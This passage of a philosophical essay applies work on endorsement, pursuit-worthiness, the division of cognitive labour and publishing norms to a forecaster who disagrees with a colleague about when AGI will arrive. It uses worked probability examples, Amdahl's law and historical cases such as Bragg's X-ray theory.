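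This gives the right answer about sandwiches, but it relies heavily on standards that he leaves open, which might be conventions or might follow from the nature of the subject. He also counts a researcher's enthusiasm for a theory and her access to a brain scanner as legitimate reasons, because they make her more productive. Lunch also makes her more productive, so somebody has to decide which aids to productivity count. Timeline forecasting is a young field, and people in it may not agree on that yet.

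### Choosing what to endorse

A researcher may have evidence for one theory and extrinsic reasons for another. Fleisher weighs them with a decision rule, on which she should endorse the theory with the highest expected value:

EV(endorsing a) = Σ P(S | endorsing a) × u(endorsing a in S)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, S. P is the researcher's credence, and u is the value to her of endorsing a if S is the actual state. If u were unrestricted, it might include her salary, so Fleisher puts five constraints on it. He takes the first three from the philosopher Patrick Maher.

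- **Truth:** endorsing a theory is worth at least as much if the theory is true as if it is false.
- **Information:** endorsing a more specific theory is worth at least as much as endorsing a vaguer one, provided the specific theory isn't contradictory.
- **Contradiction:** endorsing a contradiction is never worth more than endorsing something else.
- **Marginal contribution:** endorsing a theory is worth more when the researcher's own work would add more to the project's chance of success.
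- **Inertia:** once she has endorsed a theory, endorsing it becomes worth much more to her than it was before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ellie gives the signalling theory a 30% chance of being true and the warning theory 70%. Because so few people work on signalling, endorsing that theory is worth 5 if it is true and 1.5 if it is false, compared with 3 and 1 for the warning theory. The expected values are 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 2.55 for signalling and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 for warning, so she endorses signalling even though she thinks it is less likely to be true.

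Then a field study goes badly and her credence in signalling falls to 10%. Endorsing the signalling theory now has an expected value of 1.85, against 2.8 for the alternative, so without inertia she would switch. But suppose that having endorsed the theory has doubled its payoffs for her, to 10 if it is true and 3 if it is false. Its expected value is then 3.7, so she stays with it.

There is some case for inertia, because changing research programmes is expensive and bad results are sometimes misleading. But with these numbers Ellie would stay with her theory at any credence above zero. Fleisher sets no upper limit on inertia, so a researcher with enough of it would have no reason to stop until she knew that her theory was false. The constraint also makes a foolish first choice as hard to abandon as a wise one. It would be easier to defend if the bonus were no larger than the real cost of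 switching.

The P in the formula is the endorser's credence, and her endorsement doesn't count as evidence for it. When the field study goes badly, P falls to 10%, whatever she goes on to endorse. She avoids the difficulty the forecaster had in trying to choose a credence for its benefits, because her credence and her endorsement are separate attitudes from the start and she doesn't have to pretend that one is the other.

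### Connie's problem

The same separation may solve a problem for conciliationists. Many competent philosophers reject conciliationism, so a conciliationist who follows her own advice ought to lose confidence in it. Fleisher's *How to Endorse Conciliationism* discusses an epistemologist called Connie whose credence in the view drops below 50% for this reason.

Her critics can argue that she is no longer justified in believing conciliationism and should give it up. Or they can argue that she should follow steadfastness instead, since she now has more confidence in it. Conciliationism would then lead her both to lower her credence and to keep it where it was, which is impossible.

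The first attack assumes that people shouldn't stay committed to a theory they aren't justified in believing. The second assumes that people should follow the rules of whichever theory they think most likely. Fleisher rejects both assumptions because they would make researchers drop promising theories whenever the evidence shifted. Connie can lower her credence in conciliationism and still endorse it. She can keep defending it at conferences, and if her peers eventually agree with her, she may be able to believe it again.

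She endorses conciliationism only in her research and doesn't believe it, so what should she do about the restaurant bill? According to Fleisher, the disagreement itself gives her reason to be less sure of her sum, so she doesn't need the theory. Similarly, a person who doesn't believe utilitarianism can still buy someone apples instead of oranges because apples would make the recipient happier.

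Likewise, what the forecaster should think about 2032 depends partly on her colleague's estimate, whether or not she has settled the philosophical questions about disagreement.

Fleisher also considers a principle that researchers should follow the rules of the theories they endorse, as long as the effects stay mostly within their research. If Connie lowered a credence because of this principle, she would have to keep the lower credence to her research and hold another for everyday life. Forecasters have good reason to avoid splitting their credences this way, because ministers and employers use the probabilities their research produces. Fleisher says his solution works without the principle.

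A pragmatist might say that Connie has practical reasons to go on arguing. Fleisher resists this because he thinks a conciliationist should have an epistemic defence of her view. The dispute matters little for the forecaster, because her reasons for working on slow progress leave her credence at 40% whether they are epistemic or practical.

### Spines and sincerity

Some philosophers find acceptance without belief rather weak. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Jackson imagines saying that factory farming is immoral and being told that she can't rationally believe this, because philosophers disagree, but may still act as if it were true. This is little comfort to her because she wants to take a stand on her deepest convictions everywhere, whereas someone who endorses a theory in one field can drop it outside work and even endorse a conflicting theory in another field.

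Fleisher illustrates the complaint with an embarrassing example. He gives a conference talk asserting virtue reliabilism (roughly, the view that justified beliefs come from reliable abilities), then says over drinks afterwards that he is only about 40% confident it is correct.

Fleisher thinks that how confident someone should be despite disagreement depends on the case. He thinks he knows that factory farming is wrong, since he can see that the animals suffer, and he can discount much of the disagreement because people enjoy meat and grow up in societies that encourage them to eat it. But nobody can simply see that an abstract theory like virtue reliabilism is true, and its opponents have no such obvious bias, so he thinks humility requires low confidence in it. Someone can still show courage by working on such a theory. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren pursued the theory that bacteria cause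 peptic ulcers when most of their profession thought it was false, and they turned out to be right. Fleisher thinks the value of the inquiry could have justified the risk to their careers, even though the evidence available at the time couldn't have.

The example of Marshall and Warren shows that someone can be brave in pursuing an unlikely theory. But they may have been convinced of theirs all along, in which case they aren't examples of endorsement without belief.

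The other complaint is that endorsement is insincere. Fleisher answers that sincerity mainly means not intending to deceive. Someone who says "Go home!" while secretly wanting the other person to stay is insincere, whatever she believes. An endorser who wants to help inquiry, and whose audience understands what she is doing, doesn't deceive anyone. Her sincerity therefore depends partly on her listeners, and a reader of forecasts may not know that researchers sometimes assert things they don't believe.

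Zach Barnett thinks a sincere commitment should reflect how things seem to the person herself, leaving aside what others think, an attitude he calls inclination. Endorsement mixes in other people's opinions, which could spoil the benefit of averaging independent judgments. Fleisher replies that an inclination is one reason among others for choosing what to endorse, and that people can report their inclinations separately when a group wants to combine them. A forecaster's inclination is close to the estimate she makes from her own evidence. The 20% she reached alone, her overall 40% and the theory she has chosen to champion may differ, so she can have three things to report.

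### Believing it anyway

Fleisher and several others hold that nobody is justified in believing a controversial philosophical theory, which Jackson calls the no-belief view. She makes the more radical proposal that philosophers may believe such theories as long as their credences are middling or even low. On her view, disagreement should change a philosopher's credence, but the belief can stay.

This requires belief and credence to have different functions. For Jackson, a credence measures how strong the evidence is, while to believe something is to take a stand on how the world is. In one of her more modest cases, a philosopher might believe libertarianism about free will (the view that people have a freedom that determinism would rule out) while giving it 55% and dividing the rest between two rivals. In other cases, the credence is below 50%. If one horse has a 48% chance of winning and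 each of its two rivals has less than 30%, it may be reasonable to believe that it will win.

In another example, which Jackson takes from Martin Smith, a witness who is 85% reliable says that a bus from the Blue Bus Company hit someone. It then emerges that the company ran only 5% of the buses in that part of town that day. The probability that it was a Blue Bus is (0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15), or about 23%, but Jackson thinks a person may still believe the witness. Many readers will think the calculation shows that believing the witness would be a mistake.

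In the horse race, a favourite with a 48% chance is more likely than not to lose, so it seems irrational to believe that it will win. Jackson answers that inquirers want to find the true theory and not merely to rule one out, so they should compare a theory with its specific rivals. That has some appeal in philosophy, where the rivals are distinct, named theories, but dates can be grouped in many ways. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2032 can make that the favourite by splitting the remaining 60% into 2033 to 2045 and everything later, with 30% each. If he doesn't split it, "not by the end of 2032" is the favourite. It would be odd if what he may believe about AGI depended on how he grouped the dates.

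Jackson limits her thesis to philosophical views. Even if it applied to forecasts, it wouldn't justify the forecaster in staying at 20%, because Jackson wants credences to respond to disagreement. At 40%, the forecaster might be allowed to believe outright that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2032, since she thinks that 60% likely, but her argument was about her credence. Neither side of this dispute defends staying at 20% for the good of the group.

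Fleisher and Jackson also disagree less than they seem to about what people should do. Fleisher now allows that someone may believe and endorse the same claim, and he wants bets and policy advice to be based on beliefs and credences, not endorsements. Jackson would generally let people act on their beliefs, though she makes an exception for serious risks and admits she isn't fully satisfied with her answer.

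### Whether the part takes over

A person who defends a claim every day may end up believing it. Elgin cites Pascal, who recommended this method to people who wanted to believe in God. His advice was much like the plan open to Firth's scientist, which was to go to services and keep devout company.

Several of Fleisher's conditions resemble Pascal's programme. An endorser argues for her theory, reasons from it and organises her work around it, and will probably spend much of her time with people who do the same. Pascal's advice can't show how often endorsement turns into belief, because it isn't data about researchers. But Fleisher's claim that endorsement stays compartmentalised describes how the attitude should work, and people may not manage it. Calling her attitude endorsement wouldn't by itself have protected Hallsson's partisan reasoner, who argued for 20% all winter and drifted to 10%.

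A forecaster can guard against this more easily than most researchers because her credence is a number. She can write down her overall probability before she starts a project and every few months afterward, along with the evidence that changed it. If the number keeps falling and she has recorded no evidence to explain it, her work is probably affecting her judgment.

### A model that gives 20%

It isn't obvious what accepting a probability would mean, because a premise is something a person can reason from as true, and 20% is neither true nor false. The forecaster could accept the claim "the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 is 20%". But if she accepted it in every context, she would have to bet and give advice at 20%, and accepting it would be another way of refusing to revise her estimate.

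She does better to accept a model. Fleisher allows for this in a note, where he says that someone who thinks of theories as models can endorse the claim that a given model is accurate enough. Suppose hers is a model in which the time experiments take and the supply of computing power limit progress, so that automating the programmers speeds things up only a little. Call the claim that this model is accurate enough M, and suppose that if M is true, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is 20%. Her overall credence is then

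P(AGI) = P(M) × 0.2 + P(not M) × P(AGI | not M)

If she gives M a 50% chance of being true, and AGI has a 20% chance if M is true and a 60% chance if M is false, her overall credence in AGI is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 40%. She can hold that credence and still accept M for her research, deriving its consequences and defending it against objections. She could also accept M if she gave it only a 25% chance, in which case an overall credence of 40% would require AGI to have a chance of about 47% if M is false.

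But if her overall credence is 40%, she can be at most 75% confident in M. That limit comes from assuming that AGI is certain to arrive if M is false, so that 0.2 × P(M) + 1 − P(M) = 0.4. If she finds that she is 90% sure of M, she hasn't really moved to 40%, even if she wrote 40% on the form.

Suppose evidence arrives that is twice as likely if M is false as if it is true, such as AI research speeding up in a way that would be surprising under M. Her credence in M falls from 50% to 33%. If nothing else changes, her overall credence rises to 0.33 × 0.2 + 0.67 × 0.6, or about 47%. She may still accept M and keep working on it, and the model's estimate is still 20%. Colleagues who see her defend M at the next meeting might conclude that her view hasn't changed, although her overall credence has risen by seven points.

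The model's 20% matches the estimate she made from her own evidence, but it needn't. Before she heard from her colleague, she may have reached that estimate by weighing several models, some with probabilities much higher than 20% and some much lower. If so, the model she chooses to work on could give 5%, and accepting it would not commit her to telling the minister either 5% or 20%. If he asks how long the country has, she should tell him 40%, and she can add that she spends most of her week on a model that gives a lower probability.

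## When a minority view deserves to be worked on

If the forecaster spends most of her week on a model of slow progress, her colleagues may reasonably ask why she chose it over the others she could have worked on. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who received about fifty preprints a week and couldn't have given them all a fair hearing even if he had dropped everything else. He had to decide that most weren't worth pursuing, even though he hadn't shown they were false.

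An idea is pursuit-worthy if it is reasonable to spend effort developing and testing it. Improbable ideas can qualify, but many don't, so the forecaster needs a better reason to work on her view than the fact that hardly anyone shares it.

### Laudan's two contexts

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished two contexts in which scientists judge theories. In the context of acceptance, they ask whether a theory has earned enough support for them to treat it as true. In the context of pursuit, they ask whether it deserves more work. (His "acceptance" is stricter than Cohen's or Bratman's, since a theory has to earn it by its record.)

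Laudan measured scientific success by the problems that a research tradition solves. He thought scientists should accept the tradition that currently solves the most problems in its field, but should choose which to pursue by how fast each has recently progressed. Suppose an old tradition has solved 60 problems, only one of them in the last five years, and a new one has solved eight, all in the last five years. A scientist who followed Laudan would rely on the old tradition and could reasonably work on the new one.

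Some nineteenth-century chemists treated John Dalton's atomic theory in roughly this way. Jöns Jacob Berzelius did extensive work on atomic weights while drawing attention to the theory's many problems. According to Nyrup, Berzelius was trying to find out whether chemists should accept the theory.

A theory's rate of progress can be a misleading sign of its promise when few people are working on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity, which stagnated between about 1925 and 1955 before a major revival. Its progress was slow at least partly because most physicists were working on more fashionable topics. If a theory had to be progressing quickly to deserve work, general relativity would not have qualified in 1940.

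A forecaster can excuse a minority view's meager results by saying that few people have worked on it, but the excuse is not very strong. Models of stalled AI progress may have achieved little because hardly anyone builds them, or because the few people who tried found nothing, and the meager results alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Worth pursuing for whom

People who argue about whether an idea deserves work are sometimes answering different questions. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer distinguish these questions with a schema in which working on X is rational for Y exactly when it helps achieve a set of goals, Z.

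The goals may be purely epistemic, such as explaining something, or they may include practical and ethical goals. Forecasters could learn a great deal from an experiment that let AI systems improve themselves without supervision, but it could still be far too dangerous to run.

A view can deserve work from one researcher or from a whole community. A geologist in the 1920s could have judged that Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift deserved the field's attention without dropping her own research to work on it. Šešelja and colleagues call this judgment about the field an evaluative stance. A judgment about what a particular person should work on is a research directive, and it can take account of her skills and equipment.

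They use this distinction against Thomas Kuhn, who thought science needed rational people to disagree because a shared method of choosing theories would lead everyone to choose the same one. Alexander Rueger argued similarly. But several theories can meet a shared standard at once. Ten scientists may agree that two theories deserve work, and five can then work on each. A field can therefore pursue diverse research without disagreeing about what is true or even what is promising, so it doesn't need a holdout for that purpose.

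The choice also depends on the budget. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a very promising theory that would use up all of a research centre's money. The centre might do better to fund two cheaper theories, even if one of them is a little less promising.

### What there is to learn

Nyrup treats the choice as a problem in decision theory: a hypothesis is worth pursuing to the extent that the researcher can expect to learn something valuable from it. In his simplest model, she may end up accepting hypothesis h, rejecting it or suspending judgment. Suppose she begins by suspending judgment, and count a correct conclusion as +1, a mistaken one as −1 and continued suspension as 0. (He leaves the values open.) Her expected gain is then

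P(h) × [P(accept | h) − P(reject | h)] + P(not h) × [P(reject | not h) − P(accept | not h)]

A researcher may face a hypothesis that is easy to refute but hard to establish. If it is false, her tests have an 80% chance of leading her to reject it and a 5% chance of leading her to accept it. If it is true, they have a 20% chance of leading her to accept it and a 5% chance of leading her to reject it. The expected gain, measured as the chance of a correct conclusion minus the chance of a wrong one, is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.45 at a credence of 50%. At 20%, it is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.63. Of two such hypotheses, the less likely one is better to test, because she will probably get a clear answer. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce similarly advised inquirers over a century ago to start early on a hypothesis that won't occupy them for long unless it is true.

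The gain disappears once she has accepted or rejected the hypothesis and is certain she was right, because further work could then only mislead her.

This simple version ignores costs, which can decide whether an idea is worth working on. In the late 1980s physicists looked for a "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of roughly 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded the idea as refuted, but some carried on with the experiments. Nyrup, drawing on Allan Franklin's account, explains that the equipment was already in place, so for little extra money they could improve their techniques and check for other departures from Newton's law of gravitation.

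Duerr and Fischer also weigh the benefits of pursuing an idea against the resources it takes, mainly mental effort, but they don't think anybody can calculate the result. On their "virtue-economic" account, the benefits lie in the theoretical virtues the idea may turn out to have, such as accuracy, explanatory power and fertility (a capacity to suggest new research). An idea takes less effort to pursue if it is simple, fits with established knowledge or comes with a clear plan for developing it.

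A well-informed and impartial judge should weigh these virtues. She checks her weights against theories she regards as great successes and against her general view of science, adjusting all three until they fit together. Two competent judges may still reach different answers.

They deliberately leave out what they call social reasons, such as how many people already work on an idea. The forecaster can therefore use their account to judge whether her model is promising, but not whether an eleventh person should join the ten already working on it.

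### String theory

Physicists have spent decades on string theory, which they can't test directly. It replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, and it might one day unify gravity with the other three fundamental forces. A direct test would need energies several orders of magnitude beyond those of existing accelerators. The theory also has something like 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, and nobody knows which one describes our universe.

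Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, defended string theorists' confidence in their theory in a 2013 book. He argued that it has no serious rival for unifying all the forces, that it unexpectedly explains things that had seemed unrelated, and that similar theories in high-energy physics have succeeded before. He thought such arguments could support a theory even without experimental tests. George Ellis and Joe Silk responded in *Nature* with an appeal to defend the integrity of physics.

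Cabrera argues in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that both sides of the string theory debate confuse reasons for believing the theory with reasons for working on it. If physicists have only one serious candidate for a unified theory, they have a good reason to develop it, but much weaker evidence that it is true, since the right theory may be one that nobody has thought of. Critics can make the opposite mistake. Peter Woit treated the theory's lack of predictions as a reason to give it up, but a theory that predicts nothing yet may still be worth developing.

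Some features that make a theory attractive to work on also limit how probable it can be. Cabrera compares Newton's theory of gravity with the combination of Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. If Newton's theory implies those laws, it can't be more probable than they are, since it is false whenever any of them is. But it covers far more, which gave physicists much more to investigate. Similarly, every detail in a scenario like *AI 2027* makes the whole scenario less likely, but the detail also let Naam compare it with data. A reader who takes the detail as a sign that the scenario is probably right is mistaking a reason to work on it for evidence that it is true.

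The confusion doesn't explain the whole dispute. Cabrera acknowledges that Dawid has explicitly called his arguments reasons to believe the theory, so Dawid apparently sees the difference and thinks the evidence is stronger than his critics do. Lee Smolin, one of the theory's best-known critics, agrees that it deserves work. He mainly objects that it gets too much of physicists' attention. Physicists could share all his doubts about its truth and still not know how many of them should work on it.

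### Ten researchers

In a 1990 article on the division of cognitive labour, Philip Kitcher examined how a community should divide its researchers, and Michael Strevens later developed the idea. The simplest version needs only a little arithmetic.

Suppose exactly one of two rival hypotheses is true. All ten researchers in the field give the favourite a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Anyone working on the true hypothesis has a 50% chance of establishing it, independently of everyone else, and nobody can establish the false one. The chance that the field finds the truth through n researchers on the favourite is 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and the chance that it does so through m researchers on the other is 0.2(1 − 0.5ᵐ). The total depends on how they divide:

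| On the favourite | On its rival | Chance of finding the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.799 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.898 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.947 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.969 |

The best division puts six researchers on the favourite and four on the rival. The first researcher on the favourite adds 0.4 to the chance of success, and each one after that adds half as much as the one before. The seventh would add only about 0.006, while a fourth person on the rival adds 0.0125. These additions are the marginal contributions that Fleisher counts when a researcher decides what to endorse. Dividing the researchers eight to two, in proportion to the probabilities, would put too many on the favourite.

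Nobody has to change their credence to divide the work this way. The four who work on the rival can still think the favourite is four times as likely to be true. In this example, the field gets the full benefit of diverse research even though all ten people agree completely.

A community may still have trouble getting anyone to volunteer to work on a minority view. A researcher who wants the best chance of personally finding the truth will choose the favourite, which offers a 0.4 chance, over its rival, which offers 0.1. Kitcher thought working on an inferior theory made sense only for someone who put the community first or wanted something other than the truth, such as fame.

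The desire for fame would help a little here. Suppose the researchers who chose the true hypothesis share the credit equally if any of them establishes it. If all ten work on the favourite, each can expect about 0.08 of the credit, while one who switches to the rival can expect 0.1. After she switches, a second researcher could expect 0.075 by following her and 0.089 by staying, so nine end up working on the favourite and one on the rival. Strevens studied a different incentive, the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, and argued that it helps to divide scientists efficiently between research programmes.

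Kitcher also worried that pursuing a probably false theory is likely to produce more falsehoods. Nyrup replies that a reliable test of a false theory will usually show that it is false, which is worth knowing. By contrast, researchers may have little left to learn from a well-established theory.

The six-and-four division depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of adding researchers to a hypothesis shrinks. If each researcher had only a 5% chance of establishing the true hypothesis, the first 28 should all work on the favourite, because each would add more there than as the first person on its rival. In a field of ten, nobody should work on the minority view. In the example, people also can't change projects as results come in, as real researchers would.

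### Working on a slow forecast

Duerr and Fischer quote Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit, which includes making a hypothesis precise, relating it to others, drawing out its consequences and testing them. For a timeline forecaster, this means building a model, working out which signs would appear well before the forecast date, and collecting data to check for them.

To get numbers out of the forecaster's model, in which experiments and computing power limit progress, suppose that a fraction w of the time a research project takes goes on waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, and that AI makes the rest of the work a times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

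1 / [w + (1 − w)/a]

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. If w is a quarter, making the rest of the work three times as fast doubles the overall speed. Making it ten times as fast only triples the overall speed, roughly, and no value of a can make the whole project more than four times as fast. (She would also have to estimate how much research remains before AGI to get a probability for 2032.)

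Lifland and his colleagues inferred that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. Her model of slow progress is consistent with that doubling if the work that isn't waiting for experiments has become three times as fast. A rival model with no bottleneck needs that work to be only twice as fast. The two models differ more as AI improves. If that work becomes ten times as fast, her model gives an overall speed-up of about 3.1 times, while the rival gives ten times.

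So she can look for evidence years before the end of 2032 by comparing how much faster individual tasks are getting with how much faster whole projects are getting. Either result would be useful, just as physicists expected to learn a lot from the Large Hadron Collider's search for the Higgs boson whether they found the particle or ruled it out. To make the comparison, she needs records of how long projects wait for computing power, perhaps from a survey of researchers or from a company willing to share its logs.

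Her project still has to pass tests of promise, cost and neglect. It is promising if its predictions differ from rival models' and can be checked soon, and if it gives her an obvious next step. The bottleneck model does reasonably well on both counts, as long as she can get the records.

Whether the work is worthwhile also depends on what else she could do with the time. A few weeks with published data would take little time from other work, but two years of negotiating for access to a company's logs might not be worth it, particularly if she could have spent them finding errors in the models her colleagues already use.

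To judge whether her work is neglected, she should count the people doing it rather than the people who share her opinion. Her estimate is ordinary on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but perhaps nobody there is measuring how long experiments wait for computing power. At the AI Futures Project, where her estimate is unusual, she would add little if several people were already modelling bottlenecks. Holding a minority opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether her work is needed, and the work would be just as useful if she changed her mind.

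### What fails the tests

Suppose a forecaster announces that AGI won't arrive before 2060 but offers no model and no sign to watch for in the meantime. He may be right, but he has given his colleagues nothing to work on. They can decline to spend time on his view without claiming that it is false.

A model can also fail because it fits any result. If the forecaster raises w whenever projects go more slowly than she expected and lowers it whenever they go faster, her model predicts nothing. She can guard against this by writing down a range for w before the results come in. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme degenerating when it only explains facts after they are known and no longer predicts new ones.

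Nor is it enough for a contrarian to point out that nobody else is working on his idea. With ten researchers who each have a 50% chance of success, the field would maximise its overall chance by putting two of them on a hypothesis with a probability of only 1%, because extra researchers on the favourite soon add very little. The first of the two would add 0.005 to the field's chance of success and the second 0.0025. If each researcher could add 0.01 by doing something else, nobody should work on the 1% hypothesis, but all four on the hypothesis with a probability of 20% should stay, since even the fourth adds 0.0125.

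Cabrera considers and rejects a rule that nobody should work on an idea whose probability is below some minimum, such as 10%, because scientists often have good reason to work on models they know to be false. One model of how the ocean absorbs heat assumes that the ocean is infinitely deep, so its probability is, strictly speaking, zero. Timeline models are false in the same way, since they leave out most of what companies and governments do. A forecaster can sensibly ask how likely it is that her model is accurate enough to be useful, but she has to weigh other things too.

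### Whether there are general criteria

Paul Feyerabend objected to Lakatos that a research programme which seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, so nobody can say when scientists should abandon it. Lakatos largely gave in, and said that a scientist could rationally stick to a degenerating programme if she admitted its poor record. The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought Lakatos had conceded too much. A traveller choosing between two roads around a mountain, one usually clear and the other often blocked, has good reason to take the first, even though an avalanche could block it in the next five minutes.

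Musgrave's traveller knows how often each road is blocked. Forecasters have no such record for models of AGI, because no AGI timeline has yet reached its end. They can check only a model's smaller predictions, such as how much progress would speed up this year.

Samuel Schindler raises a more general doubt, suggesting that almost anything is permissible in pursuit as long as scientists are consistent, act ethically and don't work against their own goals. Cabrera answers that scientists who have a hunch about a theory usually have reasons for it, which they can find if they think about it, though he allows that those reasons may depend on the purpose of a particular inquiry. That seems a fair reply to the idea that pursuit is all guesswork, but it doesn't provide a general rule.

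Duerr and Fischer don't promise one either. They expect competent judges mostly to agree, because scientists already share a stock of admired theories, such as relativity and the modern theory of evolution, that they can check their standards against. AGI forecasters have no such stock. One may admire models that extrapolate a long trend, another may prefer detailed accounts of how research gets done, and neither can point to a forecast of AGI that came true. They could reasonably disagree about whether the bottleneck model deserves a year of somebody's time, but neither would have much reason to spend that year on the bare announcement about 2060.

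## What a dissenter may argue and assert in public

A forecaster who has built a bottleneck model will want to publish it and defend it at conferences. Her model implies a 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2032, while her overall credence is 40%. People would remember her paper better if it concluded flatly that AGI won't arrive by then. But many philosophers think people should assert only what they know, or at least what they believe. Since she thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by then, she can't claim to know that it won't, and she may not even believe it.

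### What an assertion is for

Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford, has argued in several publications that people domesticated dogs twice, in separate places. In 2016 he and his co-authors wrote that genomics and archaeology "reveal" this dual origin. When a journalist asked how confident he was, he said that if he was being bold he would put it at 7 out of 10, because they still had no conclusive evidence.

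Fleisher, in *Endorsement and Assertion*, thinks Larson did nothing wrong. He argues that assertions do two different jobs in research, and illustrates them with an invented biologist called Gerry, who reasons as follows:

1. If fossil DNA tests give a certain result, people domesticated dogs twice.
2. Gerry ran the tests and got that result.
3. So people domesticated dogs twice.

Biologists in the example dispute what such tests can show, so Gerry expects her colleagues to attack her first claim and her conclusion, and the field benefits when they do. Fleisher calls this the advocacy role. But her colleagues weren't in her laboratory and will normally take her word for the test result, which then becomes part of the evidence everyone in the field uses. Claims in this evidential role must meet a much higher standard, because nobody could rely on the evidence if researchers reported results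 as freely as they promote theories.

Fleisher uses a model from linguistics, built around the "question under discussion", to explain how both kinds of assertion can occur in one conversation. In this model, people share a stack of questions they are trying to answer and a common ground, the information they all accept for the purposes of the conversation. To assert something is to propose an answer to one of the questions. If nobody objects, the answer enters the common ground and rules out whatever is incompatible with it.

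Fundamental questions, such as how many times people domesticated dogs, are at the bottom of the stack. Questions about evidence, such as what the DNA test showed, are at the top, because people answer them to settle the fundamental ones. Answers to questions about evidence have to meet the field's standards for evidence, but someone who answers a fundamental question only has to endorse her answer rationally, which she can do without believing it. If Gerry's colleague Susan favours a single domestication, she has to object or let Gerry's answer stand, and if she objects, she has to give the others a reason. So a theory can start a useful argument even if its advocate doesn't believe it.

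The forecaster can divide her own claims into advocacy and evidence. Her claim that waiting for experiments will hold AI research back until after 2032 is advocacy, and she may make it to other modellers who will argue with her. If she also reports that a quarter of the time in the projects she surveyed was spent waiting, that is evidence, and she should be sure it is correct.

### Publishing without belief

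Plakias, in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, doubts that we can rely so heavily on this distinction, because the same claim may serve one purpose for one reader and the other purpose for another. A student will accept an encyclopedia's statement that some historical philosopher was a moral realist, while a specialist may dispute it. Prejudiced readers may also treat a claim as settled when a senior man makes it but as open to debate when a junior woman does.

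Plakias therefore wants to drop the belief requirement for both kinds of claim. She limits her argument to philosophy, where she thinks readers can judge a paper by its arguments. If she recommended a paper for publication and then learned that its author had just defended the opposite view elsewhere, she would be surprised but wouldn't change her verdict. She also worries that requiring authors to believe what they publish would favour people who are untroubled by disagreement over humble people and conciliationists.

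On a timeline panel, a strict belief rule could easily give an advantage to forecasters who ignore their colleagues. Two forecasters might build the same bottleneck model, put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 20%, and then hear the same colleague say 60%. If one stays at 20% and the other moves to 40%, the rule might let only the first conclude in print that AGI won't arrive by 2032.

The usual answer is that the second forecaster can publish a weaker claim. In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter (2022) defends a general expectation that authors believe their central claims, and thinks it helps partly by making them qualify what they say. An author who isn't convinced that we live in a computer simulation can write that the evidence suggests it, or that the chances are about 50–50. Plakias replies that hedged claims attract less attention, and that the 50–50 claim was interesting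 only because others had already made the bolder ones.

Buckwalter's case for the norm is philosophical, and he notes that nobody has systematically investigated whether researchers in different fields accept it. He argues that belief responds to evidence in a way other attitudes don't, so a claim somebody believes is, other things being equal, at least slightly more likely to be true. He also thinks the expectation of sincerity lets readers trust what they can't check. He replies to Fleisher that advocacy is easy to abuse. People start arguments to get credit, promotion or attention, and a researcher who does so can always say she was promoting healthy debate.

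Buckwalter concedes that perfect obedience may not be best for a group. In computer simulations of everyday question-and-answer exchanges, communication worked best when a rule required truth and all but a few people followed it. He cautiously suggests that publishing may be similar. Even if he is right, the rule-breakers still break a rule, much as someone can help the group by holding out and still have the wrong credence.

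In *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don't believe*, Işık Sarıhan argues that when an author doubts a claim because of weaknesses in the evidence, defending it unconditionally and hiding those doubts withholds reasons her readers should have. The forecaster's main reason for doubt is that an equally competent colleague looked at the question and got 60%. She could mention that in one sentence without making her model any less interesting.

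### Bragg's neutral pairs

The physicist William Henry Bragg is a more awkward case. Between 1907 and 1912 he argued in papers and letters that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought X-rays were pulses in the ether, and Bragg knew of experiments by Charles Barkla that supported them. In 1910 he wrote privately to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that the neutral pair was the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". In 1912 physicists diffracted X-rays through crystals, which would have been impossible if X-rays were Bragg's particles.

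In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) argue that Bragg behaved as a scientist should. His theory was false, the total evidence was against it, and he seems not to have believed it, but it led other physicists to do valuable research. He and Barkla had been working with rays of different energies, and only their conflicting results showed that the difference in energy mattered.

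Dang and Bright also make a more general argument from the history of science, which shows that most new theories at the edge of research turn out to be wrong. If scientists had to believe their conclusions, they would have to either stay ignorant of that history or irrationally make an exception for themselves. Dang and Bright don't think a good system of research can demand such bad faith.

Buckwalter reads the same letters differently. Bragg often hedged in print, and his remark to Sommerfeld that he had no right to claim more suggests that he accepted the belief norm. The dates make both readings less certain, because some of Bragg's strongest public statements are from 1908 and the private letter is from 1910. He may have believed his theory in 1908 and lost confidence later.

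Instead of a belief norm, Dang and Bright suggest that a scientist may put a conclusion forward if she would be justified in believing it based only on what she properly gathered in her latest study and the earlier work her field requires her to take into account. This is close to asking for an own-evidence estimate. If that evidence supports 20%, a forecaster could publish 20% as the result of her study while her overall credence is 40%. But if her field requires forecasters to take account of one another's published probabilities, she can't leave out her colleague's 60%.

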